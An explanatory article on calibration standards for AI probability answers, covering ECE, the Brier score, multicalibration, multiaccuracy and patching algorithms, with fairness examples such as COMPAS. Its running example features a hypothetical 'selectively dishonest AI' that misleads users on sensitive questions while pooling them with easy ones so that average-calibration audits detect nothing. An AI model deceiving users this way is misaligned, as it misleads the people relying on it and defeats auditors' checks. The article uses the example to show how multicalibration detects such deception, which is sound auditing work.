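# Multicalibration and outcome indistinguishability as calibration standards for AI answers

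## What can average calibration hide?

An AI that attaches probabilities to its answers can be perfectly calibrated overall while its answers to one kind of question are badly wrong. Researchers often judge such systems by calibration, which requires, for example, that events given a 70% chance happen 70% of the time. Multicalibration and outcome indistinguishability are stricter standards from theoretical computer science that build on this older one. *Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses* (Hébert-Johnson, Kim and colleagues, 2017) proposed multicalibration to protect against discrimination by algorithms that estimate, for instance, whether a person will repay a mortgage. Dwork, Kim, Reingold, Rothblum and Yona introduced outcome indistinguishability in 2021.

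### Stated probabilities and how to score them

A predictor is a rule that assigns each case a stated probability that the outcome will be "yes". The case may be a day on which it may rain, a patient who may fall ill, or a question that someone puts to an AI. Write x for what is known about the case beforehand, f(x) for the stated probability, and y for the outcome, which is 1 for yes and 0 for no. The predictor has average calibration if, for every value v that it uses,

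E[y | f(x) = v] = v

Calibration means that among all cases given probability v, a fraction v turn out to be yes. The statistician Dawid used the example of weather in *The Well-Calibrated Bayesian* (1982). On days when the forecaster gives a 30% chance of rain, it should rain 30% of the time in the long run. He cited evidence that experienced weather forecasters come close to this.

Most predictors miss by some amount. Expected calibration error (ECE) is the gap between the stated value and the observed rate, averaged over the stated values according to how often the predictor uses each:

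ECE = Σᵥ Pr[f(x) = v] · | v − E[y | f(x) = v] |

A predictor that outputs long decimals rarely repeats one exactly, so researchers sort nearby values into bins and compare the average prediction with the average outcome in each bin. *Binary Classifier Calibration* (2014) uses ten bins. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2017) applies the same kind of measure to neural networks and also uses reliability diagrams, which plot observed accuracy against stated confidence.

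The Brier score is older. Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, wanted a way of grading forecasters at the US Weather Bureau that would give them no reason to hedge or play the system. His score is the mean squared difference between stated probability and outcome, and lower is better:

Brier score = E[(f(x) − y)²]

(Brier added up the squared errors for "rain" and for "no rain", so his figures are twice those of the yes-or-no form used here.) The score rewards honesty. Suppose the chance of yes is q and the forecaster states p. The expected score is

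q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q)

The forecaster cannot affect the last term, and the first is zero only when p equals q. Statisticians call a score with this property strictly proper.

ECE and the Brier score can rank two people in opposite orders. The Alignment Forum's wiki entry *Calibration* contrasts a person who is 60% confident and right 60% of the time with one who is 99% confident and right 90% of the time. The first has an ECE of zero and the second an ECE of 0.09. But the second person knows more, and so has a much better Brier score, about 0.10 compared with 0.24.

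Calibration still gives users a guarantee. *On Comparing Probability Forecasters* (DeGroot and Fienberg, 1983) describes a well-calibrated forecaster as one whose predictions people can accept at face value. *Calibration, Decisions, and Collaboration in Learning* (Collina, Globus-Harris and Roth, 2026) turns this into a theorem. Suppose a user's payoff lies between 0 and 1 and depends on an action and the outcome, and the user always chooses the action that would be best if the stated probability were correct. If the ECE is at most ε, no other rule for turning stated probabilities into actions can raise the average payoff by more than 2ε. This holds because, among cases with the same stated probability, an action's expected payoff depends only on the rate of yes outcomes. Replacing that rate with the stated probability changes any rule's expected payoff by at most ε on average. The user's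 rule is the best one if the stated probabilities are correct, so under the real rates another rule can beat it by at most ε for each of the two rules, or 2ε in total.

Collina and her co-authors acknowledge that the theorem covers only competing rules that use the stated probability and nothing else. A user who knows anything more about the case has no such guarantee.

### A thousand questions

A hypothetical AI answers 1,000 yes-or-no questions by giving the probability of yes. One hundred of the questions are sensitive, meaning that somebody has a reason to want users misled about them, and 90 of these turn out to be yes. Another 800 are easy, and the answer is always no. The remaining 100 are toss-ups, where nothing known beforehand favours either answer, and 50 turn out to be yes. In all, 140 answers are yes, or 14%.

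Three AIs answer the same questions. The honest AI gives 90% on the sensitive questions, 0% on the easy ones and 50% on the toss-ups. The base-rate AI gives 14% on every question. The selectively dishonest AI gives an honest 50% on the toss-ups and 10% on all 900 sensitive and easy questions.

| | Honest AI | Base-rate AI | Selectively dishonest AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated on 100 sensitive questions (90 yes) | 90% | 14% | 10% |
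| Stated on 800 easy questions (0 yes) | 0% | 14% | 10% |
| Stated on 100 toss-ups (50 yes) | 50% | 14% | 50% |
| ECE | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Brier score | 0.034 | 0.1204 | 0.106 |
| Brier score on sensitive questions only | 0.09 | 0.6676 | 0.73 |
| Correct guesses by a user who bets on the likelier answer | 940 | 860 | 860 |

All three AIs have perfect average calibration. This is obvious for the honest AI. The base-rate AI assigns 14% to every question, and 14% of them come out yes. The selectively dishonest AI assigns 10% to 900 questions, and 90 of them, or 10%, come out yes.

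The three AIs have different Brier scores. The honest AI's expected squared error is 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09 on each sensitive question, zero on each easy one and 0.25 on each toss-up. Its average is (9 + 25)/1,000 = 0.034. The base-rate AI scores 0.14 × 0.86 = 0.1204. The selectively dishonest AI has an expected squared error of 0.09 on each of 900 questions and 0.25 on each of the other 100, so it averages (81 + 25)/1,000 = 0.106.

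The Brier score ranks the honest AI first, as a strictly proper score must. But it also ranks the selectively dishonest AI ahead of the base-rate AI, even though the dishonest AI gives the worst answers of the three to the sensitive questions. An auditor also rarely has an honest AI to compare with. *Beyond calibration* (Perez-Lebel, Le Morvan and Varoquaux, 2022) gives the example of a Brier score of 0.15, which could come from a predictor that is as good as the problem allows or from a poor predictor on an almost fully predictable problem. An auditor who saw only the 0.106 could not tell which of these it was.

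### How the errors cancel

The selectively dishonest AI understates the chance of yes by 0.8 on each of the 100 sensitive questions and overstates it by 0.1 on each of the 800 easy questions. The errors total 80 in each direction. Because the AI states 10% for all 900 questions, the ECE formula averages their errors before taking the absolute value, and that average is zero.

Someone who wants to mislead users can offset a large misstatement on a few questions with small ones on many others and remain calibrated on average. A user who hears 10% on an easy question where 0% was correct will seldom notice or mind. This takes no skill, only pooling the questions to be misrepresented with many harmless ones and giving the pool's average as the answer to each. Hébert-Johnson and her co-authors described the same method as a form of discrimination. A lender who gives every member of a disadvantaged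 community the community's average chance of repaying is perfectly calibrated on that community, but the members who would certainly repay miss out on loans.

In a medical example from Perez-Lebel and his co-authors, a calibrated classifier assigns a group of people a 60% risk of cancer, and 60% of them have it, yet everyone in one subgroup may have cancer while only 20% of another does. They also show that good accuracy doesn't rule out such errors, because a calibrated classifier can be on the correct side of the decision threshold in every case while always stating the wrong probability. In *Reasoning-Aware Multicalibrated Reliability Predictors for Language Models*, Fedorova, Morosini and Podimata (2026) found the problem outside constructed examples too. A set of language-model answers had a mean stated confidence of 76.1%, and 74.7% of them were right, but the set split into one part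 with 50.0% right and another with 90.6%.

Errors cancel in ECE only among cases with the same stated value, so a tiny change in stated values can change the ECE sharply. Suppose the selectively dishonest AI gave 10.1% on the sensitive questions and kept 10% on the easy ones. Users would notice no difference, but the two kinds of question would now count separately, and the ECE would jump from 0 to about 0.16. If one bin holds both values, the errors cancel again and the measured ECE falls back to about 0.0001. An auditor who uses bins, as nearly everyone with real data has to, can therefore miss errors that the exact formula would have revealed.

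### Missing information and cancelling errors

The base-rate AI fails in a different way from the selectively dishonest AI, because its answers carry no information about the particular question. Forecasters have long known about this problem. Brier showed that the long-run frequency is the best forecast for someone who must give the same one every day, and he warned that a good match between forecast and observed frequencies does not show how useful the forecasts are. Dawid called calibration a minimal desirable property for this reason, and noted that even forecasting rain at its past frequency will be calibrated if that frequency settles down. DeGroot and Fienberg called the constant forecaster "clearly useless". In their terms it is the "least-refined" calibrated forecaster, since anyone with more informative calibrated forecasts could reproduce the constant one by discarding information.

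The selectively dishonest AI has a better Brier score because it separates the toss-ups from the rest. But one of the values it states is far too low for one recognisable kind of question and slightly too high for another.

A standard decomposition shows how the two faults relate. Let C be the observed rate of yes among cases with the same stated value, and Q the rate given everything known about the case beforehand. Charpentier and Fernandes Machado (2026), in *Decomposing Probabilistic Scores*, derive

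Brier score = E[(f − C)²] + E[(C − Q)²] + E[Q(1 − Q)]

The first term, miscalibration, is zero for all three AIs. The last term, the uncertainty that no predictor with this information could remove, is 0.034 for all three. The AIs differ only in the middle term, the grouping loss, which is 0 for the honest AI, 0.0864 for the base-rate AI and 0.072 for the selectively dishonest one. Charpentier and Fernandes Machado add that recalibration, the usual repair, which maps each stated value to the observed rate at that value, cannot reduce this term. In the example, recalibration would change nothing because every stated value already matches its observed rate.

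Both faults end up in the same term because they can produce identical answers. A fourth AI might recognise toss-ups but be unable to tell a sensitive question from an easy one. Its best honest answers would be 50% on the toss-ups and 10% on everything else, the same answers the selectively dishonest AI gives. No score computed from the answers and outcomes could separate incapacity from deceit here. *Calibrating sufficiently* (2021) describes grouping loss as the gap between the observable information and the information actually used, and that gap is the same size whatever the cause.

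If no information available beforehand distinguished sensitive questions from easy ones, 10% would be the right answer to all 900, and the 0.072 would belong to the irreducible term. Charpentier and Fernandes Machado stress that "irreducible" is always relative to what one can observe. Once somebody can tell the two kinds of question apart, 10% is wrong for both, and counting outcomes on the sensitive questions alone will show this.

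One of these faults is easier for users to notice than the other. A user can see that an AI gives 14% to everything without knowing any outcomes. But an AI that gives a confident-looking 10% in one case and 50% elsewhere appears to distinguish between cases, so its fault is harder to notice from the forecasts alone.

Perez-Lebel and his co-authors give a way to measure part of the grouping loss. They take the cases given the same stated probability, split them into regions by their features, and compare how often the answer is yes in each region. If the cases given 70% split into two equal halves with rates of 60% and 80%, the variance between the halves is 0.1² = 0.01, and the grouping loss among those cases is at least 0.01. The method doesn't measure variation within each half, so the result is a lower bound, and how much of the loss it captures depends on the choice of regions.

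### Why every check needs a set of cases

Nobody can compare a stated probability with the true probability of that one case, because each case happens only once. If an AI gives 10% and the outcome is yes, the 10% may have been wrong, or this may have been the one time in ten. *A Commentary on Statistical Assessment of Violence Recidivism Risk* (2015) observes that one prisoner's outcome likewise cannot establish that prisoner's risk, and that a group's risk is the average of individual risks that may never be observable.

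*Reconciling Individual Probability Forecasts* (Roth, Tolbert and Weinstein, 2022) describes two worlds. In the first, every day has a 50% chance of rain. In the second, God chose half of the days at random before the start of time, and rain is certain on those days and impossible on the others. The record of wet and dry days looks the same in both worlds, so no number of outcomes can tell an observer which world it is, even though each day's probability of rain is 50% in the first and either 0% or 100% in the second.

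People can measure the average outcome over a set of cases, but each case belongs to many sets. Philosophers call the resulting ambiguity the reference class problem, a name Hans Reichenbach gave it. *Reviving Frequentism* (2021) recounts John Venn's nineteenth-century example of the chance that one John Smith, aged 50, will die at 61. Roth and his co-authors use the example of Alice, a life insurer's customer, who belongs to the women of her age, the people with her blood pressure and the people in her job, among other classes. Each class has its own death rate. A class defined by everything known about Alice would have too few people in it to measure a rate.

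The 1,000 questions have the same structure. Each sensitive question belongs to three sets: the full set, where 14% of the answers are yes; the 900 questions with a stated value of 10%, where 10% are yes; and the 100 sensitive questions, where 90% are yes. All three rates are correct. Average calibration depends only on the rates in sets defined by the predictor's stated values, so the selectively dishonest AI in effect chooses the class by which others judge it.

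Hu (2024), in *Does calibration mean what they say it means*, disputes the common claim that if risk scores are calibrated within each racial group, for example, then a given score means the same thing for everyone. She argues that because people belong to many groups, calibration within one of them does not settle what the score means for a particular person. Requiring calibration within every group does not help either, because only a perfect predictor could achieve it. For any other predictor, one can collect the cases it got wrong and call those a group.

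The last step of Hu's impossibility argument depends on allowing groups that nobody could have picked out in advance. Hébert-Johnson and her co-authors consider a forecaster who gives an 80% chance of rain on each of ten days, and it rains on eight. The forecast was badly off on the two dry days, but beforehand they looked like all the others. Dawid's calibration theorem already requires whoever selects the test days to do so before seeing the weather. This rule makes Hu's argument much weaker, but her main point stands, because a finite check will always leave out some groups that people could have identified.

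Checks on sets can still refute a predictor. Dawid (2014), in *On Individual Risk*, distinguishes reasoning from group to individual, which finds the right class for a case and uses that class's rate, from reasoning that starts with individual probabilities and works out what they imply for groups. Roth and his co-authors take the second route. A predictor's stated probabilities imply an average for any set, and if the set is large and the average outcome differs, the predictor is wrong. When two predictors disagree substantially on many cases, those cases provide such a set. Suppose the honest AI gives 90% and the selectively dishonest AI gives 10% on the same 100 questions, and ninety of them come out yes. We can tell that the selectively dishonest AI was wrong without knowing the true probability for any one question. The method brings predictors into agreement, but Roth and his co-authors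 caution that predictors may agree well before they are right.

*A Unifying Perspective on Probabilities as Model Predictions* (2026) goes further and argues that the reference class problem is not a problem at all, because one can choose a prediction method that is calibrated on the sets of interest. This works for anyone who knows which sets those are. In the example, an auditor would have to think of checking the sensitive questions separately, and would need a way to recognise them without relying on the AI's answers.

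## What does multicalibration require?

Somebody has to look at the right set of questions to catch the selectively dishonest AI. Multicalibration makes this part of the standard by requiring the predictor to be calibrated on every group in a collection fixed in advance. A group is the set of all cases that satisfy some rule based only on information available before the outcome. Roth and colleagues see multicalibration as a way to build individual probabilities that agree with the data on many reference classes at once, so nobody has to decide which single class is the right one for Alice.

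### Calibration within groups

A predictor f is calibrated on a group S if, for every value v that it uses there,

E[y | f(x) = v, x ∈ S] = v

This is average calibration restricted to S. Collina and colleagues give a medical example in which half of all patients develop sepsis, but the rate is 80% among women and 20% among men. A predictor that gives every patient 50% is calibrated overall, but it is 30 points too low for women and 30 points too high for men, so requiring calibration on each sex rules it out. The least informative predictor that meets this requirement gives 80% to every woman and 20% to every man.

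The requirement became prominent in a dispute about COMPAS, a tool that estimates the risk that a criminal defendant will be arrested again. *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2016) made calibration within each group one of three conditions for fair scores. Without it, a judge who sees the same score for defendants from two groups has a reason to treat them differently.

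Calibration on a few large, separate groups, such as races or sexes, still lets errors cancel inside each group. In Hébert-Johnson and colleagues' example, the lender could give everyone in a disadvantaged community the same low probability of repayment without meaning any harm. The community's members are on average unlikely to repay, so an algorithm that maximises the lender's returns mainly learns to distinguish good borrowers from bad ones in other groups. Gopalan, Kim and colleagues call such uniform predictions for a varied group "algorithmic stereotyping" in *Low-Degree Multicalibration* (2022).

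In the simplest version, half of the community is certain to repay and the other half is certain not to. A forecast of 50% for everyone is calibrated on the community as a whole. If the lender could have recognised the reliable half beforehand, the remedy is to make that half its own group. The repayment rate in that group is 100%, so the forecast of 50% is not calibrated on it.

### The conflict with equal error rates

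Critics of COMPAS found that the tool was more likely to overstate the risk of Black defendants and to understate that of white defendants. Its defenders replied that the scores were equally well calibrated for both groups. Kleinberg and colleagues expressed the critics' complaint as two further conditions, which they called balance. The average stated probability should be the same in both groups among people whose outcome is yes, and also among people whose outcome is no.

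They proved that a predictor can satisfy all three conditions only if it predicts perfectly or the two groups have the same overall rate of yes. The argument is short. Let b be the rate of yes in a group, s₁ the average stated probability among its yes cases and s₀ the average among its no cases. Calibration makes the average stated probability over the whole group equal to b:

b·s₁ + (1 − b)·s₀ = b, so (1 − b)·s₀ = b·(1 − s₁)

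Balance requires s₀ and s₁ to be the same in both groups. But if b differs between the groups, the equation can hold in both only when s₀ = 0 and s₁ = 1, which is perfect prediction. Kleinberg and colleagues also showed that scores can nearly meet all three conditions only if the predictions are nearly perfect or the groups' rates are nearly equal.

Kleinberg and colleagues did not recommend one condition over another, but Hébert-Johnson and colleagues chose to strengthen calibration and defended the choice by comparing two cities. In City A, the forecast described earlier gives, a year ahead, an 80% chance of rain on each of ten days, and it rains on eight. In City B, the forecast gives 20% on each of ten days, and it rains on two. Both forecasts are calibrated, but balance fails because the days that stayed dry had a forecast of 80% in A and 20% in B. The mayor of A might complain that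 her sunny days were as sunny as B's and that the gloomy forecasts hurt tourism. But nobody could have told A's dry days from its wet ones a year ahead, and A really was the rainier city, so unequal error rates do not by themselves show discrimination.

Their medical example is Tay-Sachs disease, which is much more common among Ashkenazi Jews than in the general population. A genomics company that equalised its error rates across Ashkenazi and other customers would have to understate the risk for Ashkenazi customers. Multicalibration would require accurate predictions in both groups, even if this meant more false alarms among Ashkenazi customers.

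The argument has limits, which Hébert-Johnson and colleagues acknowledge. A group's low repayment rate may result from past discrimination that lowered its members' salaries, and a lender may then have good reason to favour them beyond what the true probabilities justify. Multicalibration does not correct unfairness in the outcomes. This objection matters most when people use a probability to decide who receives something. It matters less for an AI that estimates the chance of rain, since it should give different answers for the two cities.

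### Multiaccuracy

Hébert-Johnson and colleagues also defined a weaker condition, now known as multiaccuracy. It requires that on every group in the collection the average stated probability match the observed rate. Gopalan and colleagues write it, for each group S, as

E[1{x ∈ S} · (y − f(x))] ≈ 0

where 1{x ∈ S} is 1 for cases in the group and 0 for all others. This is enough to reject the 50% forecast for every sepsis patient, once women are one of the groups. But it ignores how a predictor distributes its probabilities inside a group.

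Suppose that half the cases in a group have a 30% chance of yes and the other half have a 70% chance, and that the predictor swaps the two. The average prediction and the observed rate are both 50%, so the predictor is multiaccurate on this group. But only 30% of the cases given 70% turn out to be yes, and a user who always picks the answer the predictor rates as more likely will be right 30% of the time instead of 70%. A multiaccurate predictor can also be overconfident. In an example from Hébert-Johnson and colleagues, every member of a group has a 50% chance of yes, and the predictor gives 100% to half of them and 0% to the rest. The average is correct, even though people with the same chance receive opposite predictions.

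Gopalan and colleagues study conditions between multiaccuracy and multicalibration. The next one up also requires the error to average out after multiplication by the stated probability:

E[1{x ∈ S} · f(x) · (y − f(x))] ≈ 0

Within the swapped group, this average is ½ · 0.7 · (0.3 − 0.7) + ½ · 0.3 · (0.7 − 0.3) = −0.08, so the swap no longer passes. The added condition also provably prevents overconfidence, in the sense that the average squared stated probability on a group cannot exceed the average squared true probability. A predictor can still satisfy both conditions and make errors. If it states 30%, 50% and 70% equally often in a group and the observed rates are 35%, 40% and 75%, both conditions hold exactly, although the middle forecast is 10 points too high. Multicalibration also excludes this error, because it checks each stated value separately.

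### Overlapping groups

Multicalibration also allows the groups to overlap, and a small example shows why this matters. A hypothetical AI answers questions on medicine and law in English and Spanish, with equal numbers of questions in the four combinations. The answer is yes at these rates:

| | English | Spanish | Both languages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine | 20% | 80% | 50% |
| Law | 80% | 20% | 50% |
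| Both subjects | 50% | 50% | 50% |

An AI that answers 50% to every question is calibrated on medicine, law, English and Spanish, but it is wrong by 30 points in each of the four combinations of subject and language. An auditor who checked the answers by subject and then by language would miss these errors.

The auditor needs groups that combine the two features, and in this example one such group is enough. Suppose the AI's answers depend only on subject and language, and the auditor adds the English medical questions to the collection. The AI must then state 20% for those questions. It cannot also state 20% for the Spanish medical questions, because it would then be stating 20% for all medical questions, and half of their answers are yes. So it must state the true rate for the Spanish medical questions, 80%. By the same reasoning about the English questions, it must state 80% for English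 law, and therefore 20% for Spanish law.

### Measuring the error

A predictor is perfectly multicalibrated on a class of groups if the calibration equation holds for every group in the class and every stated value. Real predictors miss by some amount. *The Sample Complexity of Multicalibration* (2026) measures the miss, for a class G, as

MC(f; G) = max over g in G of Σᵥ | E[g(x) · 1{f(x) = v} · (v − y)] |

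Here g(x) is 1 for cases in the group and 0 for the rest. For each group and each stated value, the gap between statement and outcome is averaged over all cases, with cases outside the group or with another stated value counted as zero. A group's error is the sum of the absolute values of these averages over the stated values, and the overall error is that of the worst group. Collina and colleagues write a group's error equivalently as the group's share of all cases multiplied by the ECE within the group. For the AI that always answers 50%, each cell in the table above has an error of ¼ × 0.3 = 0.075.

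Researchers use different versions of multicalibration. *The Sample Complexity of Multicalibration with an ERM Oracle* (2026) also defines a stricter one, swap multicalibration, which picks the worst group separately at each stated value and adds up the errors. In *The Statistical Scope of Multicalibration*, Noarov and Roth (2023) square the gaps and allow a larger error within smaller groups. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues measured errors relative to the size of each set, but enforced the standard only on groups above a minimum size and allowed exceptions for a small fraction of each group.

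All of these versions make some allowance for small groups, whose observed rates are noisy. If a predictor correctly gives 50% to ten cases, the observed rate will differ from 50% by about 12 points on average through chance alone. With 1,000 cases, the average difference is about 1.3 points. A class with thousands of small groups will nearly always contain some that look badly miscalibrated by chance. Multiplying each group's error by its share of the cases keeps these chance errors from dominating the maximum.

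Weighting errors by group size gives small groups weaker protection. If a group makes up 1% of cases, its weighted error cannot exceed 0.01, whatever the predictor says about its members. As a compromise, Guy, Haimovich and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring multi-calibration*, propose dividing each group's calibration error by the standard deviation that chance would produce if the predictor were perfectly calibrated. A group then counts roughly in proportion to the square root of its size, so small groups lose less weight. In their experiments on benchmark data, the metric became noisy without this correction.

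Adding up the errors over stated values also catches errors that are spread across many values. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues warned that a predictor could spread a group over many values, leaving too few cases at any one value for the error there to exceed a fixed tolerance. For example, the selectively dishonest AI could use ten slightly different values near 10% for the 100 sensitive questions, with ten questions at each value, nine of which have the answer yes. The weighted error at each value would be only about 0.008, but the total would still be about 0.08.

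### The 1,000 questions by group

The weighted errors of the three AIs on the 1,000 questions are:

| Group | Share of questions | Honest AI | Base-rate AI | Selectively dishonest AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All questions | 100% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Sensitive | 10% | 0 | 0.076 | 0.08 |
| Easy | 80% | 0 | 0.112 | 0.08 |
| Toss-ups | 10% | 0 | 0.036 | 0 |

Both AIs score perfectly on average calibration, but both have errors on the sensitive questions, where the rate is 90%. The selectively dishonest AI states 10%, so its weighted error is 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.08. The base-rate AI states 14%, so its weighted error is 0.1 × 0.76 = 0.076.

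The selectively dishonest AI's error is as large on the easy questions as on the sensitive ones, because the two errors must cancel for it to be calibrated overall. In general, if a predictor is calibrated on all cases but miscalibrated on one group, its weighted error on everything outside that group is equal in size and opposite in direction. An auditor who could recognise the easy questions would therefore also catch this AI, even without having thought about sensitive ones, but an auditor who could recognise only the toss-ups would miss it.

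The choice of tolerance matters as much as the choice of groups. The sensitive questions are only a tenth of the total, so an auditor who accepted any error up to 0.1 would pass the selectively dishonest AI however large its misstatements on them. To keep the ECE within that group below 0.05, the auditor needs a tolerance of 0.1 × 0.05 = 0.005.

Even the ranking of the two faulty AIs depends on the weighting. If errors count in proportion to group size, the base-rate AI is worse, with a maximum weighted error of 0.112 against 0.08 for the selectively dishonest AI. Under the square-root weighting of Guy and colleagues, both AIs do worst on the sensitive group, and the selectively dishonest AI is worse, with about 0.27 against 0.24 for the base-rate AI. The square-root weighting suits an auditor who worries about serious errors on a few questions.

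### Which groups to include

If the class contains a single group with everyone in it, multicalibration is just average calibration, and the base-rate AI passes. Multicalibration still requires little when the list of groups is short. Each case is either in or out of each group, so k groups produce at most 2ᵏ patterns of membership. As *The Sample Complexity of Multicalibration* points out, a predictor can meet the standard by learning the average outcome for each pattern, without distinguishing between cases that share a pattern.

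At the other extreme, every distinguishable case is its own group. *Three Types of Calibration with Properties and their Semantic and Formal Relationships* (2025) notes that a predictor then passes only if it states the true probability for each individual. But if errors are weighted by group size, a single case counts for so little that this holds only if the auditor tolerates no error.

In practice, multicalibration is more demanding on large groups. Hu argued that only a perfect predictor is calibrated on all groups, and the weighted formula makes this more exact. One group can contain all the cases whose probability the predictor overstates, and another all the cases whose probability it understates. Errors cannot cancel within either group, so at least one of them has a weighted error of at least half the predictor's average distance from the truth. For the selectively dishonest AI,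 that average distance is 0.16. It overstates the probabilities for the easy questions and understates them for the sensitive ones, and each group has a weighted error of 0.08.

Nobody can enforce calibration on every conceivable group from a limited sample, because that would amount to learning every individual's true probability. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues imagine an auditor who, after seeing the outcomes, finds a set of people who did better than predicted. The learning algorithm may have overlooked their potential, or they may have been lucky. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues therefore require calibration on all the sets that could have been identified efficiently from the data, and only on those.

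A group is computationally identifiable if a simple rule, applied to the data about a person, determines whether that person belongs. The rule might be a combination of four attributes, a small decision tree or any circuit (a network of elementary logical operations) up to a chosen size. Even the simplest of these kinds of rule can define many groups. With 20 yes-or-no attributes, there are 4,845 ways to choose four and 16 ways to set each choice, which makes 77,520 groups. Most random collections of people are not computationally identifiable, because no rule describes them much more briefly than a list of their members.

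The groups can be unrelated to race or sex, and they can be generated automatically. Guy and colleagues use a program that picks a feature at random, splits the cases at that feature's median, keeps one half at random, and repeats until about ten cases remain. Every set along the way becomes a group.

The true probabilities always pass, however large the class of groups. If each case in a set has a true probability of 70%, then 70% is the right rate for that set and for any part of it that a rule could pick out beforehand. Adding groups therefore never forces a predictor that gives the true probabilities to change its answers, whereas requiring balance can. Noarov and Roth find that, under mild technical conditions, the true values of a quantity always pass exactly when that quantity minimises the expected value of some score. The mean qualifies because it minimises expected squared error,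 and quantiles such as the median also qualify, but the variance does not. Suppose one kind of case always has outcome 0 and another always has outcome 1. The variance is zero for each kind, so a correct predictor of variances gives both the same value. But if the two kinds are equally common, their combined variance is 0.25, so the correct predictions fail the calibration test.

A class does not have to be huge to force a predictor close to the truth. *The Sample Complexity of Multicalibration* gives an example where the cases lie in a row and the true probability rises along it. For any stated value, a cut-off point in the row separates the cases with true probabilities below that value from those above it. Groups that approximate all the possible cut-offs therefore prevent errors from cancelling. The number of groups needed grows only as a power of the logarithm of the number of cases,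 and the average distance from the truth is at most a logarithmic factor times the multicalibration error. This works because the groups match the way the truth varies. The groups for single subjects and single languages in the table of medical and legal questions did not match it, and an AI that was 30 points off everywhere passed.

A larger class also cannot make up for missing data. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues describe a lender who knows only whether each applicant belongs to the disadvantaged community. No rule can then pick out the members who would repay, and one low probability for all of them is multicalibrated. Likewise, if nothing in the auditor's records distinguished the sensitive questions from the easy ones, a stated 10% would look right in every large group of these questions that the auditor could form.

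## How is a multicalibrated predictor built, and what does it cost?

If a predictor fails multicalibration, its answers are too high or too low for some group at some stated value. The simplest repair is to correct those answers, check again, and repeat until no violations remain. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues proved that this procedure always ends.

### Patching

The procedure can start from any predictor, such as one that states 50% for everything or a neural network that somebody has already trained. It then repeats four steps:

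1. For every group and every stated value, take the cases in the group that receive that value. Measure their share m of all cases and the gap g between the stated value and their observed rate of yes.
2. Find the group and value with the largest violation, measured by m·g². If all violations are within the tolerance, stop.
3. Reset the stated probability of these cases to their observed rate, and leave all other cases alone. This correction is a patch.
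4. Return to step 1 with the patched predictor.

(Hébert-Johnson and colleagues patch any violation they come across, not necessarily the largest, and they treat nearby stated values as one.)

It isn't obvious that the procedure ends, because a patch on one group can spoil the calibration of another group that overlaps with it. The proof follows the Brier score. Let v be the stated value of the patched cases and r their true rate of yes. Their expected squared error is (v − r)² + r(1 − r) before the patch and r(1 − r) after it. The difference is g², and the patched cases make up a share m of the total, so

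Brier score before − Brier score after = m·g²

The Brier score is between 0 and 1, so if every patch lowers it by at least δ, there can be at most 1/δ patches. Suppose the procedure only patches gaps of at least 10 points in sets with at least 1% of the cases. Each patch then lowers the score by at least 0.01 × 0.1² = 0.0001, so the procedure must stop within 10,000 patches. If it starts by predicting 50% for every case, the initial Brier score is 0.25 and it must stop within 2,500.

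The limit on the number of patches doesn't depend on the number of groups. In Hébert-Johnson and colleagues' version, if every group contains at least a share γ of the population and the tolerance is α, the number of patches is at most a constant times 1/(α⁴γ).

The finished predictor is the original predictor plus an ordered list of patches, such as "if the question is sensitive and the current value is 10%, change it to 90%". Its complexity therefore depends on the number of patches and on how hard it is to check whether a question belongs to a group. The true probabilities can be far more complicated than the predictor. In *From Pseudorandomness to Multi-Group Fairness and Back*, Dwork, Lin and colleagues (2023) used a result from cryptography to rule out a general method for making predictors that take less computation to run than the group rules they must satisfy, even if the predictors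 only have to be multiaccurate.

### Patching the dishonest AI

Suppose the auditor of the 1,000 questions uses only two groups, all questions and the sensitive questions. Patching the selectively dishonest AI then takes two steps:

| | Questions patched | Change | m·g² | Brier score | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | | | | 0.106 | 0 |
| First patch | 100 sensitive questions at 10% | 10% to 90% | 0.1 × 0.8² = 0.064 | 0.042 | 0.08 |
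| Second patch | 800 questions still at 10% | 10% to 0% | 0.8 × 0.1² = 0.008 | 0.034 | 0 |

The final answers are the same as the honest AI's. The auditor didn't need a rule for recognising easy questions, because once the sensitive questions had moved to 90%, only easy ones were left at 10%, so the error on them showed up in the group of all questions.

The first patch made the ECE worse because it corrected the understatements that had been cancelling out the overstatements on the easy questions. An auditor who checked only the ECE would have rejected this patch, even though it removed most of the AI's error.

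The same two groups improve the base-rate AI less, which states 14% on everything. The first patch moves the sensitive questions to 90%, and the second moves the other 900 questions to their average of 5.6%. The procedure then stops, with a Brier score of 0.056. The auditor needs another group, one that separates the toss-ups from the easy questions, to lower the score to 0.034. The dishonest AI's stated values already made this distinction, and patching preserves the distinctions a predictor makes.

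Patching one group can also make patches necessary in groups that overlap it. In the earlier example of medical and legal questions in two languages, once the English medical questions were added as a group, a multicalibrated predictor had to predict the true rate for every combination of subject and language. Patching reaches those rates in four steps, one for each combination, and lowers the Brier score from 0.25 to 0.16, the best possible value.

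### Why accuracy does not suffer

Developers can calibrate a predictor on many groups without giving up accuracy, at least when accuracy means the Brier score, because the formula for a patch shows that every patch lowers that score. Collina and colleagues call this a "do-no-harm" guarantee and recommend such corrections after ordinary training.

Hébert-Johnson and colleagues proved a more general version that doesn't depend on patching. Take any existing predictor, and let the groups include the sets of cases to which it gives each of its stated values. If a new predictor is multicalibrated on these groups, then

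improvement in Brier score ≥ average squared change in the answers − a small error term

where the error term shrinks with the tolerance. A large change to the answers must therefore be a large improvement. In the run above, the average squared change is 0.1 × 0.8² + 0.8 × 0.1² = 0.072, which is exactly the fall from 0.106 to 0.034. A developer can also include the sets defined by several competing predictors, and the result will be nearly as accurate as the best of them.

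A patch is guaranteed to reduce error only on average over the cases it changes, so individual predictions can get worse. Suppose a predictor states 10% for a group in which half the cases have a true probability of 10% and the other half 90%. The patch changes every prediction in the group to 50%. The average squared error falls from 0.41 to 0.25, but for the half that the predictor had right, it rises from 0.09 to 0.25. Fixing those predictions without losing the improvement on the others requires a rule that separates the two halves.

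### Searching for violations

The proof limits the number of patches, but the algorithm still has to find each violation. A computer can check every group on a short list, and even the 77,520 groups in the earlier example are manageable. But rules that combine ten of 100 yes-or-no attributes define nearly 18 quadrillion groups, which is too many to check one by one.

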